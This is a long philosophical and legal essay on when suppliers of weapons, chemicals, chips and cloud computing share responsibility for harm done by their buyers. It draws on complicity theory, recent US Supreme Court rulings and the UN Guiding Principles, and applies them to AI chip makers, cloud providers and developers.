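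Foot's scheme does capture an important difference between first supplying someone and resupplying them during the harm. A dealer who sells a militia its first rifles at most removes an obstacle. If the militia runs out of ammunition in the middle of a massacre and the dealer sends more, then on Foot's account he is sustaining the massacre, and so doing harm. A cloud provider that keeps renting machines to a customer it knows is carrying out a cyberattack looks more like the dealer sending ammunition than the dealer making his first sale.

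Barry and Øverland classify supplying the means as an especially serious form of enabling harm. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry gives the example of a rich country that sells arms to a dictatorship, which uses them to terrorise its people. The country contributes to the terror by knowingly giving others the means to do harm, which he calls "a particularly problematic way" of contributing. In *Responding to Global Poverty*, Barry and Øverland discuss such conduct under "boosting factors", which make the reasons against an act of enabling more stringent. Barry's *Précis of Responding to Global Poverty* mentions supplying the means among the disturbing ways in which the affluent seem to enable harm through trade.

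Selling arms to a dictatorship is so serious because the buyer will use them to terrorise people and the seller knows this. Supplying the means can't alone make the sale so serious. In their paper on trade, Barry and Øverland compare a tariff on food from a poor country with a subsidy that gives a rich country's own farmers the means to undercut it. They think the tariff is perhaps slightly harder to justify, because it puts an obstacle in some people's way, while the subsidy helps others to get a good. Here, supplying the means is the milder act. But unlike the dictatorship, which wrongs the people it terrorises, the subsidised farmers do nothing wrong by growing food.

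It remains unclear why the arms sale only enables harm. Ammunition contains plenty of stored energy, and Barry and Øverland count the release of stored energy as a complete causal process. The most likely answer is that the regime's decision to fire comes between the sale and the harm.

### Does a free choice break the chain?

Many software developers already hold that they aren't responsible for harm a user chooses to do. Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022) describes research on contributors to open source projects, who said they just provided a neutral tool and left the ethics to users they often didn't know. The free software movement goes further and guarantees everyone the freedom to run a program for any purpose, including a harmful one.

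The intervening-agent argument puts this reasoning more exactly:

1. When someone freely and knowingly chooses to do harm, that choice breaks the causal chain between the harm and whatever other people did earlier.
2. People are responsible for a harm only if an unbroken causal chain connects their conduct to it.
3. A buyer who misuses a product freely and knowingly chooses to do harm.
4. So the supplier is not responsible for the harm.

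The claim about free choice comes from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959), which examined how lawyers and ordinary people talk about causes. In one example, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. If a breeze fans the flames and the forest burns, the man has burned it down. But if the flames are about to die out and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, we say that the stranger burned down the forest. Hart and Honoré thought that when we trace a harm back through its causes, we normally stop at a free, deliberate and informed act by someone who intended the harm. We don't stop at people who were deceived or coerced. If I give a nurse a syringe of poison, tell her it is medicine, and she injects a patient with it, I have killed the patient.

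This is plausible as an account of who did what, and it supplies the clause that Woollard's definition seemed to need. The shopkeeper didn't kill the neighbour, because the man with the knife did. But Hart and Honoré accepted that responsibility can extend beyond the causal chain, to people who persuade others to do harm or give them the opportunity. A decorator who leaves a customer's front door unlocked may be responsible for what a thief takes.

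In a harsher example from Barry, ten people meet to decide whether to hire a hitman to break a rival's legs, and eight vote in favour. The hitman does the job of his own free will, yet all eight are surely responsible too. Barry was arguing that voters can be responsible even if no single vote was decisive, but his example also shows that people can share responsibility for harm that someone else freely chooses to do. The eight voters wanted the rival's legs broken, whereas the shopkeeper may only have wanted to sell a knife, so the example doesn't settle the shopkeeper's case.

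### Three accounts of complicity

Complicity means sharing responsibility for someone else's wrong by knowingly helping or joining in. Philosophers who write about it agree that a person's free choice to do harm doesn't clear everyone who contributed earlier, but they give different reasons.

The legal philosopher John Gardner argued in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that accomplices play a causal role through principals, the people who commit the wrong themselves. The shopkeeper affects whether the neighbour lives by affecting what the killer does. The killer's choice changes the kind of contribution the shopkeeper makes, but doesn't cancel that contribution.

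Gardner also answered suppliers who protest that we are responsible only for our own actions. He agreed, but thought that my actions include contributing to yours. He compared this to his promise to submit the paper for publication. Only he could keep it, but others could remind him of it, encourage him or even force him to keep it, and they might have had as much reason as he did to care that he kept it. Similarly, only the buyer can fulfil his own duty not to kill, but this doesn't mean that the shopkeeper can ignore whether he will.

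Some philosophers think that each of us should give more weight to avoiding our own wrongs than to preventing other people's. Gardner was inclined to think that everyone should care equally about all wrongs, in which case even failing to prevent a murder can make someone an accomplice to it. But he limited this on practical grounds, because we are usually better placed to prevent our own wrongs than other people's, and stepping in to stop a wrongdoer typically demands more of us and achieves less than refusing to help him. Even on Gardner's view, then, we can expect more of the shopkeeper, who can refuse to sell the knife, than of a passer-by who would have to wrestle it away.

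Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that we are accountable for what we intentionally take part in, even if our help makes no difference. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which thousands of airmen took part although hardly any of them individually affected how much of the city burned. Another legal philosopher, Michael Moore, also holds that many accomplices' wrongs are not causal. Gardner replied in *Moore on Complicity and Causality* that they all are. The dispute matters most to a supplier who says that someone else would have sold the same thing.

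Under Kutz's account, it is easier to hold people responsible for joining in a harm than for selling the means to do it. The airmen all meant to take part in the raid. A shopkeeper who sells a knife only for the money intends to take part in a sale, and it is doubtful whether he takes part in the murder, even if he knows about it. This seems too lenient, because the neighbour's family would be unlikely to accept his motive as an excuse if he knew what the buyer planned.

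Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin avoid this result in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) because they don't require the helper to share the wrongdoer's purpose. In their view, a helper is complicit if they voluntarily contribute to someone else's wrong and know, or should know, that they are doing so. The degree of complicity depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the helper contributed and how much they knew, and it is greater if the helper shares the wrongdoer's aims. Lepora and Goodin discuss the aid organisations that looked after Rwandan refugees in Zaire after the 1994 genocide, in camps controlled by people who had organised the killing. The organisations didn't want to strengthen the killers, and they had good reason to feed the refugees. We can say they were complicit to some extent and still think they might have been right to stay.

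This account is the most useful of the three for judging suppliers, since most suppliers sell to people whose aims they don't share. It also lets us say that a supplier acted wrongly without saying that it committed the same wrong as the buyer. English criminal law has long allowed courts to try a helper as a principal offender. Kaiserman (*Against Accomplice Liability*, 2021) objects to treating a helper as guilty of the principal's crime.

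If these philosophers are right, the intervening-agent argument fails because responsibility doesn't require an unbroken causal chain. Someone who sold a killer his weapon may truthfully say "I didn't kill him." That is a reason to classify the sale as enabling harm rather than doing it, but not a reason to think the sale was innocent.

### Four ways to sell a knife

What the shopkeeper knew makes a great difference, as four versions of the sale show:

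- **No warning.** The shopkeeper has no reason to think that any of his customers would hurt anybody.
- **Known odds.** He knows that a few of the people who buy knives use them to kill, but he can't tell which.
- **Suspicion.** This customer is agitated, complains bitterly about his neighbour and asks which blade goes deepest.
- **Known plan.** The customer says that he is going to kill his neighbour tonight, and the shopkeeper believes him.

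Whether or not a shopkeeper knows that a buyer plans to do harm with a knife, he sells the same knife and the buyer makes the same free choice. The intervening-agent argument doesn't depend on what the supplier knew, so if it were enough to excuse a shopkeeper who had no warning, it would also excuse one who knew the plan. Hardly anyone would accept that. The shopkeeper who had no warning must therefore be innocent for some other reason, and the obvious one is that he couldn't have known.

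We need some such excuse for ignorance, whatever we think of suppliers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that the doctrine of doing and allowing leads to paralysis. Almost anything we do may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so if causing harm is so hard to justify, perhaps we should do as little as possible. A shopkeeper who had to answer for every unforeseeable use of his stock could likewise never safely sell anything.

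A seller who knows only the odds of harm is harder to judge. Suppose one knife in 50,000 is used to kill someone. A single sale is then very unlikely to arm a killer, but a chain of shops that sells 500,000 knives can expect to arm ten. Its managers can foresee this, even if they have no idea which buyers will kill. We let them sell knives anyway, because people need to cook and the risk from each knife is small. If one misuse of a product could kill 100,000 people, the same odds would mean an average of two deaths per sale, and only an extraordinary benefit could justify selling it.

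A supplier might say that it only made the harm possible and that the buyer made it happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing this distinction with the one between doing and allowing harm. If someone slips small doses of poison into her victim's meals and he dies, she has killed him, even if he had a 20% chance of surviving. Low odds of harm make a sale easier to justify, but they don't change what kind of act it is. They also give the seller a reason to look for cheap ways to tell dangerous customers from harmless ones. A seller who deliberately avoids finding out can't plead ignorance in the way that a seller who had no warning can.

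Suspicion raises the question of how sure the shopkeeper has to be. Barry and Øverland's book compares two approaches to people who are unsure whether they have contributed to a harm. On a threshold approach, they have no responsibility until the evidence reaches a certain standard, whereas an expectations approach counts even a small probability. Barry's *Précis* rejects proof beyond reasonable doubt as the standard for ethical questions about poverty. It recommends that affluent people who are in doubt err on the side of overcompensating the poor, because undercompensating them would be the worse mistake.

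The same reasoning applies before a sale. If the shopkeeper refuses an innocent man, he loses a few pounds and offends a customer, but if he serves a guilty one, the neighbour dies. So he should refuse, or at least ask some questions, well before he is certain. But he needs real evidence. If he suspects people because of their accent or skin colour, he wrongs them and will probably miss the killer.

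A shopkeeper who knows the plan is in the same position as the country that armed the dictatorship. He is complicit on both Gardner's account and Lepora and Goodin's, though courts have their own tests for when a seller becomes a helper in a crime. Still, selling the knife seems somewhat different from using it. We might forgive a shopkeeper who handed over the knife because the customer threatened to break his arm, but we would not forgive him for stabbing the neighbour himself to avoid the same injury.

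AI suppliers mostly start out knowing only the odds that someone will use their product to do harm. A chip maker or cloud provider deals with particular customers, so it can come to suspect one of them or even discover a plan. A company that posts model weights on a public website may never learn who downloads them. It can improve its estimate of the odds, but it usually cannot come to suspect a particular person before that person has the model.

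### When the buyer means no harm

Now suppose the customer is a juggler who plans to practise with the knife above a crowded pavement. He is confident and doesn't want to hurt anyone, but he drops the knife and it injures a passer-by. This is closer to reckless development than to misuse.

The intervening-agent argument is weaker here. Hart and Honoré's free choice breaks the causal chain because the person who makes it intends the harm, whereas the juggler chose to take a risk without intending the injury. The shopkeeper therefore can't say that someone else decided to hurt her. He can say only that the juggler decided to take the risk, and if the shopkeeper knew about the pavement, he made the same decision.

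A seller may know what a buyer openly plans to do without knowing how dangerous it is. A shopkeeper who knows nothing about juggling may reasonably believe a juggler who has practised for years and says his act is safe. But he can't rely on the juggler's word for long if other jugglers keep telling him that the man drops things. Likewise, a cloud provider can notice that outside experts think a developer's safety methods are inadequate, even if it understands those methods less well than the developer does.

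Complicity also requires that the buyer do something wrong. If the juggler took every sensible precaution and a bird flew into the knife, the shopkeeper would have contributed to an injury but not to a wrong. Whether a chip maker is complicit in an AI disaster therefore depends partly on whether the developer was reckless or only unlucky, and people may still dispute this long after the event.

In one respect a supplier can be more deeply involved with a reckless developer than with a terrorist. Kutz's account seemed too easy on the shopkeeper because he had no part in the killer's project. But a cloud provider may want its customer to build a more powerful model, and may provide engineers or money as well as machines. It is then taking part in the project intentionally. If carelessness is built into the project, for example because the partners have agreed on a schedule that leaves no time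 for testing, the provider can't easily blame the developer alone.

### When a machine acts last

When people lose control of an AI system, the system is the last to act before the harm, and it may do something that no human chose. Woollard's 2023 paper considers a simpler machine, the driverless car. Suppose the car is taking a passenger to hospital along a narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped in front of it. The passenger will die if the car stops, and the pedestrian will die if it doesn't. Woollard argues that the car should be required to stop, as a human driver would be, and that the best explanation for this is that driving on would be doing harm.

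When a driverless car injures someone, it is unclear who does the harm. Rain that soaks me doesn't violate my rights, and a driverless car is not quite like rain or a person. Our settled practice is to treat an ordinary car as an extension of its driver's body. A driver whose car skids towards a pedestrian, and who is too frightened to swerve, does harm although she doesn't move and doesn't want to hit anyone. Woollard, in *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, remarks that we can recognise who is responsible for a familiar vehicle even if we can't explain the principle behind it. Nobody has the same relation to a driverless car that a driver has to an ordinary one.

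Quinn thought that someone does harm through an object if they control it and intend what it does, so on his account the train passenger kills the man on the track. Woollard rejects this with the case of a man who sees a log rolling towards his enemy. He could easily stop it with a stone, but he does nothing because he wants his enemy hurt. He has control and a wicked intention, yet he only allows the harm. The frightened driver also does harm without intending it. Quinn's test would be little use anyway if a developer lost control of an AI system, since the developer would neither control the system nor intend what it did.

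Woollard concludes that existing concepts may not settle the matter, and that we may need new conventions. We could decide that a designer, owner or user counts as doing what the machine does, or we could treat the machine as an agent in its own right. Woollard thinks either would be a legitimate extension of our present practice, but that it would be wrong to conclude that no constraint on doing harm applies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm similarly argues that if doing harm is wrong because of the victim's moral status, it shouldn't matter whether the harm comes from a person or a machine.

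The choice of convention affects the intervening-agent argument. Brian Talbot and colleagues argue that machines are not agents and are closer to natural disasters than to people. If so, an AI system's behaviour is no more a free and informed choice than the breeze in the bracken, and it can't break a causal chain. We would have to trace the harm back to a human decision, perhaps the developer's to run the system or the supplier's to provide it. Christian List thinks that engineers could build machines capable of moral responsibility. A developer could then blame the machine as the shopkeeper blames the killer, but this would be a poor excuse if the developer had made the machine and set it to work, just as the killer's choice was no excuse for the shopkeeper who knew the plan.

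Sven Nyholm suggests a more practical way of deciding who is responsible. If people can still adjust a machine's settings and switch it off, we can think of them as its supervisors and hold them responsible as we do the senior members of a team. A chip maker usually has no such power over a model that runs on its chips. A cloud provider has some, because it can shut off the computers the model runs on even if it can't change the model. But the systems people worry about most are those that nobody can switch off, and they don't meet Nyholm's condition.

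Woollard's paper also matters for suppliers who appeal to their property rights. Geoff Keeling describes a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. A driverless car could save the crowd by accelerating into him, which would kill him, and Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require this. Woollard disagrees if the car is empty, at least on the assumption that hitting the motorcyclist would be permissible. A human driver can object to having her body used to save others, but the owner of an empty car can object only to the use of property. That objection gives much weaker grounds for refusing to prevent harm, and it depends more on the terms on which a society lets people own things. Chips and data centres are property too, so a supplier that claims it merely allowed harm, because the tool the wrongdoer lacked belonged to the supplier, is relying on a right that a society could have granted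 on condition that suppliers sell with care.

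## What courts and official standards ask of suppliers

Courts have long had to decide when a seller becomes a party to the buyer's wrong. Their decisions show where the law has separated selling from helping, but they don't prove what is morally right, because judges also have to consider whether anyone can prove the facts, whether a strict rule would discourage useful trade, and whether a legislature should make the rule instead. A company that behaved badly can win in court on any of these grounds.

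### The elements of aiding and abetting

In American law, aiding and abetting means helping another person commit a crime or a tort (a wrong for which the victim can sue). The leading test for torts comes from *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 federal appeals court decision. Bernard Welch, a burglar, killed Michael Halberstam during a break-in. Linda Hamilton, who lived with Welch, had kept the books for his trade in stolen goods. She took no part in the break-in, but the court held her liable for the death.

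Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) reproduces the Supreme Court's official summary of a later case, which sets out the three elements of the Halberstam test:

- The person whom the defendant helped committed a wrongful act that caused an injury.
- The defendant was generally aware, when giving the help, of playing a part in something illegal or wrongful.
- The defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong.

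Courts decide whether help was substantial by looking at the nature of the wrong, how much help the defendant gave and for how long, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship to the wrongdoer, and the defendant's state of mind. They often weigh knowledge and assistance together, so the less the defendant helped, the more guilty knowledge the victim must show.

During oral argument in the Twitter case, a lawyer illustrated the element of awareness with an example, recorded in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. A farmer can't open the padlock on the gate to his neighbour's pasture, so he asks you for bolt cutters and you cut the lock for him. He then steals the neighbour's sheep. You removed the barrier and your help was substantial, but you did not aid and abet the theft, because you didn't know he was planning it.

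Legal systems disagree about whether knowingly assisting a crime is enough to make a helper liable. Under a knowledge standard it is, while a purpose standard also requires that the helper wanted to assist the crime. International war crimes tribunals have generally applied a knowledge standard, while the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court refers to helping "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. The choice matters a great deal to suppliers. For example, a shopkeeper who sells a knife to a customer he knows is about to commit murder, and who cares only about the money, meets the knowledge standard but arguably not the purpose standard.

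### Four cases in the US Supreme Court

In 2017, a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that covers anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. The family said the companies had known for years that ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms. It also said the companies' algorithms had recommended ISIS videos.

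The Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). It accepted that ISIS had committed a wrong and that the companies knew they were playing some part in its activities. But the family did not allege that anyone had used the platforms to plan the attack, or that the companies had treated ISIS differently from other users. The Court thought the claim rested mainly on "passive nonfeasance", or failure to act, and it found no duty to cut off customers after learning that they were using the service for illicit ends.

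The Court in effect treated the companies as having allowed harm rather than enabled it. This is debatable, since the companies' own machines carried the videos every day. A cloud provider that kept serving a customer after learning of a crime might hope for the same treatment. But a provider that negotiates a contract with a particular developer and lends it engineers could hardly claim that their relationship is as distant as Twitter's was with its users.

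*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) arose from Mexico's suit against seven American gun manufacturers, which it accused of aiding and abetting dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers for the drug cartels. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) explains that Mexico had to allege more than negligence because a federal statute protects gun makers from most suits over the criminal misuse of their products.

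Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, had little doubt that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. She also accepted that the manufacturers could have done more to find those dealers and cut them off, but the Court held that this was not enough to make them liable. An ordinary merchant who knows that some customers will misuse his goods is liable for their crimes only if he takes further steps to promote those crimes. Mexico also had not named the guilty dealers, and the manufacturers sold only to wholesalers, who supplied the dealers.

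Kagan contrasted the gun makers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction the Court upheld in 1943. The pharmacy supplied morphine to John Tate, a small-town doctor who distributed it illegally. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but Direct Sales sold Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods. It kept supplying him after the Bureau of Narcotics warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

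Under American law, a supplier that knows only how likely its product is to be misused is fairly safe from a charge of aiding and abetting. Its legal risk grows when one customer orders far more than any lawful purpose could explain and the supplier pushes for more sales despite a warning from officials.

The Court went further on 25 March 2026 in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies and music publishers had sued Cox, an internet provider, because its subscribers were pirating music, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the award but still held Cox liable for continuing to serve people it knew to be infringing copyright (Morgan Lewis, *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). The appeals court reasoned that a supplier is culpable if it provides a product knowing that the recipient will use it to infringe.

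The Supreme Court reversed this decision. It held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can show this intent by proving either that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Cox had not encouraged infringement, and its service had substantial lawful uses. It had also sent warnings, suspended services and closed some accounts.

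All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the majority's rule too generous to providers. Mondaq's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* quotes her objection that a provider could now knowingly sell a connection to a company whose website hosts nothing but illegal copies. She would have kept aiding and abetting as a separate ground of liability, but she thought Cox was not liable on that ground either because it had been merely indifferent.

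*Cox* is a copyright case, and it would be rash to assume that courts will extend its rule to killing. Applied to knives, the rule would let a shopkeeper sell one to a customer who had just said he planned to murder someone, because knives have plenty of lawful uses. Cutting off a household's internet connection is a severe response to pirated songs, but refusing to sell a knife is a very small burden when it could prevent a murder.

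### Cisco and the Golden Shield

The allegations in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) were much graver, and concerned a custom-built product. The plaintiffs were members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, or relatives of members. According to the dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court, they alleged that the Chinese authorities wanted a nationwide surveillance system, the Golden Shield, to track Falun Gong members online, but that the authorities' own engineers lacked the skill to build it. They alleged that Cisco campaigned for the work and promised to tailor the system to the crackdown, and that its engineers in California then designed the system and kept upgrading it. Officials allegedly used it to identify and arrest thousands of members, and tortured some of them while confronting them with information the system had collected.

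The plaintiffs sued Cisco under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear foreigners' suits over violations of international law. One plaintiff, a US citizen, also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. On 23 June 2026, the Court held that neither statute allows suits for aiding and abetting.

In 2004, the Supreme Court left judges a narrow power to recognise new kinds of claim under the Alien Tort Statute. The Court later removed that power by a vote of 6–3. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that creating claims is a job for Congress and that such suits interfere with foreign policy. Because judges can no longer recognise new claims for violations of international law, they also can't recognise claims for aiding and abetting those violations.

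The 1991 Act lets victims sue an individual who "subjects" someone to torture. The majority read that word as implying a causal connection between the torturer and the victim, whereas someone who aids and abets may be a step or more removed. This resembles the philosophers' distinction between doing harm and enabling it, though Barrett used it to interpret a statute, not to say which conduct is worse. Sotomayor replied that a company which equips a torture chamber with all the necessary tools does subject people to torture. Only she dissented on this Act, while Justices Kagan and Jackson agreed with the majority's result but not all of its reasoning.

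Kagan and Jackson joined Sotomayor's dissent on the Alien Tort Statute. Sotomayor accused the majority of overruling the 2004 decision without admitting it, and said judges should consider the risk to foreign relations case by case. She thought the risk was small here because Congress and several administrations had already condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and China was not a party to the suit.

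The Court did not decide whether Cisco had done anything wrong. The plaintiffs sued in 2011, and fifteen years later no court had tried the facts. The justices had to assume the allegations were true, and they decided only whether these two statutes allowed anyone to sue over them. The list of questions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026) shows that, when the Court agreed to hear the case, it also declined to consider whether aiding and abetting requires purpose or only knowledge. If the allegations are true, Cisco's conduct looks much more like that of Direct Sales than that of Twitter.

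David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, fears that the decision will encourage American technology companies to work for repressive governments. But he adds in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026) that victims may still be able to sue in state and foreign courts.

### American chips in Russian missiles

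In a Texas state court on 10 December 2025, a group of Ukrainian civilians sued Intel, Texas Instruments, AMD (which also designs AI chips) and the distributor Mouser Electronics for negligence, as Brewer reported in *Ukrainian Civilians Say Intel, TI Parts Used In Russian Missiles* (2025). According to the Kyiv Post's *'Willful Ignorance'*, they filed five suits over five attacks between 2023 and 2025, one with Iranian-made drones and the others with Russian missiles.

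Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. They don't have to show that the defendant wanted the harm, or even knew of it. The Ukrainians argued that the companies knew, or should have known, that middlemen were passing their chips to Russia, and that they neglected the customer checks that US export rules require.

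The companies immediately applied to move the suits to federal court. The plaintiffs at first resisted but dropped their objection in February 2026 (Curriden, 2026, *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court*). Their lawyer said the plaintiffs had learned that the federal government had told three of the companies their practices broke export law.

At a hearing in May, the companies argued that they sold lawful products and did not know how these had ended up in Russian weapons. They said the plaintiffs had not shown that any defendant's chips were in the particular missiles that hurt them, or that the chips had got there through misconduct. They also argued that the plaintiffs had sued too late and that only the federal government may enforce export controls. RBC-Ukraine's *US tech giants fight lawsuit claiming their chips power Russian strikes* (2026)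 reports that the companies added in their written defence that Russia had legally obtained many of the components before the 2022 sanctions.

Judge Sidney Fitzwater asked how a court could know what ordinary care required of a chip company, and the plaintiffs' lawyer answered, "Expert testimony and common sense," according to Curriden's *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits* (2026).

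Fitzwater dismissed the case on 1 July 2026, in the latest reported ruling. He rejected the argument that federal law barred the claims, as Curriden explained in *Judge* (2026), but held that the plaintiffs had failed to plead causation. They needed to show that the companies' conduct was a substantial factor in their injuries and that the injuries would not have happened without it.

The dismissal shows how hard it is to sue the maker of a small, common component, though it did not establish that the companies had been careful. A victim who alleges negligence must trace the injury to a particular company's carelessness, but doesn't have to prove a guilty mind. Tracing it is very difficult when the chips have passed through several middlemen and the weapon contains parts from many manufacturers.

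### Sellers who knew

Courts have been much less forgiving when a seller knew that a particular customer was using the product to kill. In March 1946, a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a firm that supplied Zyklon B to the SS. Zyklon B was a cyanide pesticide used to kill lice and other vermin, and the SS also used it to murder prisoners in the gas chambers at Auschwitz. The prosecutors charged the men with supplying the gas while knowing what the SS would do with it, and didn't try to prove that they wanted anyone dead.

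The defendants denied knowing that their gas was being used to kill people. The court convicted Bruno Tesch, who owned the firm, and Karl Weinbacher, who ran it while Tesch was travelling, and both were hanged. With no direct evidence of what Weinbacher knew, the court had to infer it from his position and the firm's business. It acquitted Joachim Drosihn, a technician. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, had told it that no amount of knowledge could make Drosihn guilty unless he had been able to influence or prevent the supply of gas. An AI company's engineers might make the same defence, but its directors could not, because they control what the company sells.

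Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Saddam Hussein's government more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. The chemical is used in textile dyeing and in making mustard gas, which Iraq used against Iranians and its own Kurdish population. Van Anraat said he had thought the chemical was for textiles. A court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes in 2005 and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. An appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years, and the Dutch Supreme Court reduced it by six months in 2009 because the case had taken so long.

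The Dutch courts convicted van Anraat of helping with crimes he could foresee, but acquitted him of the more serious charge of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of any plan to destroy the Kurds as a group.

Both products had ordinary civilian uses, and in both cases other people decided to kill, but the courts still held the sellers responsible. The sellers would have had a much better defence under the Cox rule, which is a strong reason not to treat that rule as a general account of what suppliers owe.

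### The United Nations scale

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights make finer distinctions than criminal courts, which can only convict or acquit. The political scientist John Ruggie drafted the principles, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. They aren't legally binding, though many governments and companies use them as a standard. They distinguish three ways a company can be involved in harm to people's human rights. The examples below come from a guide the UN human rights office published in 2012.

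| The company's involvement | Example | What the company should do | Closest philosophical category |
|---|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A restaurant routinely discriminates against customers because of their race | Stop or prevent the harm, and help to put it right | Doing harm |
| It contributes to the harm | An internet company gives a government data about its users, and the government uses the data to prosecute dissidents | Stop or prevent its own contribution, use its influence to reduce any remaining harm, and help to put it right | Enabling harm, in its more serious forms |
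| The harm is directly linked to its products, services or operations through a business relationship | A clothing retailer's supplier breaks its contract by giving embroidery to child workers | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm, with no duty to put it right itself | Enabling harm, in its milder forms |

The UN scale matches the philosophical categories only roughly. Two factories that jointly poison a river each count as contributing to the harm on the UN scale, but a philosopher would say that both do harm. The scale doesn't cover a company that merely allows harm, as a passer-by does. The Guiding Principles would not require a chip maker to stop a massacre that had nothing to do with its business, even if it could.

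Most disputes about suppliers concern the border between contributing to a harm and being directly linked to it. Ruggie wrote in 2017 that which side a company falls on depends on how far it enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, how far it knew or should have known about it, and how good its precautions were. The UN human rights office gave similar advice about banks that year, and added that a bank may become a contributor if it learns of a harm linked to its lending and does nothing. A supplier can therefore go from being linked to a harm to contributing to it without changing its product. If the allegations against Cisco are true, it contributed to torture. A company whose chips are found in a missile despite thorough checks is at most directly linked to the attack, but if it ignores repeated warnings about a distributor, it is probably contributing.

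The Guiding Principles set a higher standard for suppliers than American courts do. In Kagan's account, an ordinary merchant can know that some of his customers are dangerous and do nothing without aiding and abetting their crimes. Under the Guiding Principles, a company should look for the harms its products may be linked to, deal with the most severe first, and use whatever influence it has over its customers. If it has too little influence, it should try to gain more. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after asking whether leaving would itself harm people. A company that stays should be able to show it is still trying to reduce the harm, and it must accept any damage to its reputation or finances.

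A supplier has the most influence over a customer before the customer has everything it needs. The official commentary on the Guiding Principles advises companies to begin their checks as early as possible in a new activity or relationship, when they can still build protections into the contract.

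## How much must an enabler give up?

Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company should accept some losses to protect people its products may hurt, but the principles don't specify how much. Few people think that a shopkeeper must close his business because a customer might turn out to be a murderer, or that he may sell a known murderer a knife because trade is slow. The most he must give up lies somewhere between these extremes.

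In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry measures the strength of a responsibility in two ways. A responsibility is constraining if neither avoiding a personal loss nor serving the greater good can justify violating it. It is demanding if those who have violated it must make large sacrifices to deal with the effects. A chip maker's responsibility would be constraining if the firm had to turn down a very profitable order, and demanding if, having filled the order, the firm had to spend a very large sum to limit the damage.

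Barry measures a sacrifice by what people lose, not by how much they mind losing it. A miser who hates getting mud on his boots must still wade in to save a drowning child. Likewise, a company can't escape a duty just because its managers hate to miss a sale. Barry admits that he and Øverland said little about how to compare different kinds of loss. This gap matters for companies, because a refused sale may hurt shareholders, employees and honest customers in different ways.

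### An order without numbers

Barry and Øverland hold that, other things being equal, people must give up more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and even more to avoid doing harm. Suppose Nadia owns a factory on a river, and Leo drinks the water downstream. In each version below, Leo has a one-in-ten chance of dying if Nadia puts her own interests first, and he is safe if she doesn't. Nadia knows this, and nobody else can help him.

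| Nadia's role | What she does if she puts her own interests first | The most she must give up to protect Leo (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing | A neighbour's tank has leaked into the river, and she doesn't pay to contain the spill | £10,000 |
| Enabling | A fallen tree is holding back the neighbour's spill, and she clears it so that her boats can get out | £50,000 |
| Doing | She empties her own tank into the river instead of paying for safe disposal | £500,000 |

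If protecting Leo would cost Nadia £30,000, these limits let her ignore the neighbour's spill but not clear the tree or empty her tank. If it would cost £100,000, she may clear the tree as well. Barry and Øverland's theory puts the three limits in order but gives no numbers, so it doesn't settle how far apart they are. Limits of £10,000, £11,000 and £500,000 would fit the theory just as well, and would require little more of an enabler than of a bystander. Limits of £10,000, £490,000 and £500,000 would also fit, and would require almost as much of an enabler as of a poisoner.

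The theory is slightly more helpful on the lowest limit. Barry and Øverland think that we must ordinarily make modest sacrifices, but not very large ones, to save strangers in severe need. They discuss a case from the philosopher Peter Unger in which Bob has put most of his retirement savings into a rare sports car. A runaway trolley is about to kill a child, and Bob can save the child only by diverting the trolley into his car. It seems that he must do so. Yet Barry doubts that Bob would have to transfer the same savings online to pay for emergency treatment for a neighbour's child. He thinks the difference is that Bob exposed his savings to undue risk by tying them up in a car. If he is right, a company that has staked its survival on a dangerous line of business may deserve less sympathy when doing the right thing would ruin it.

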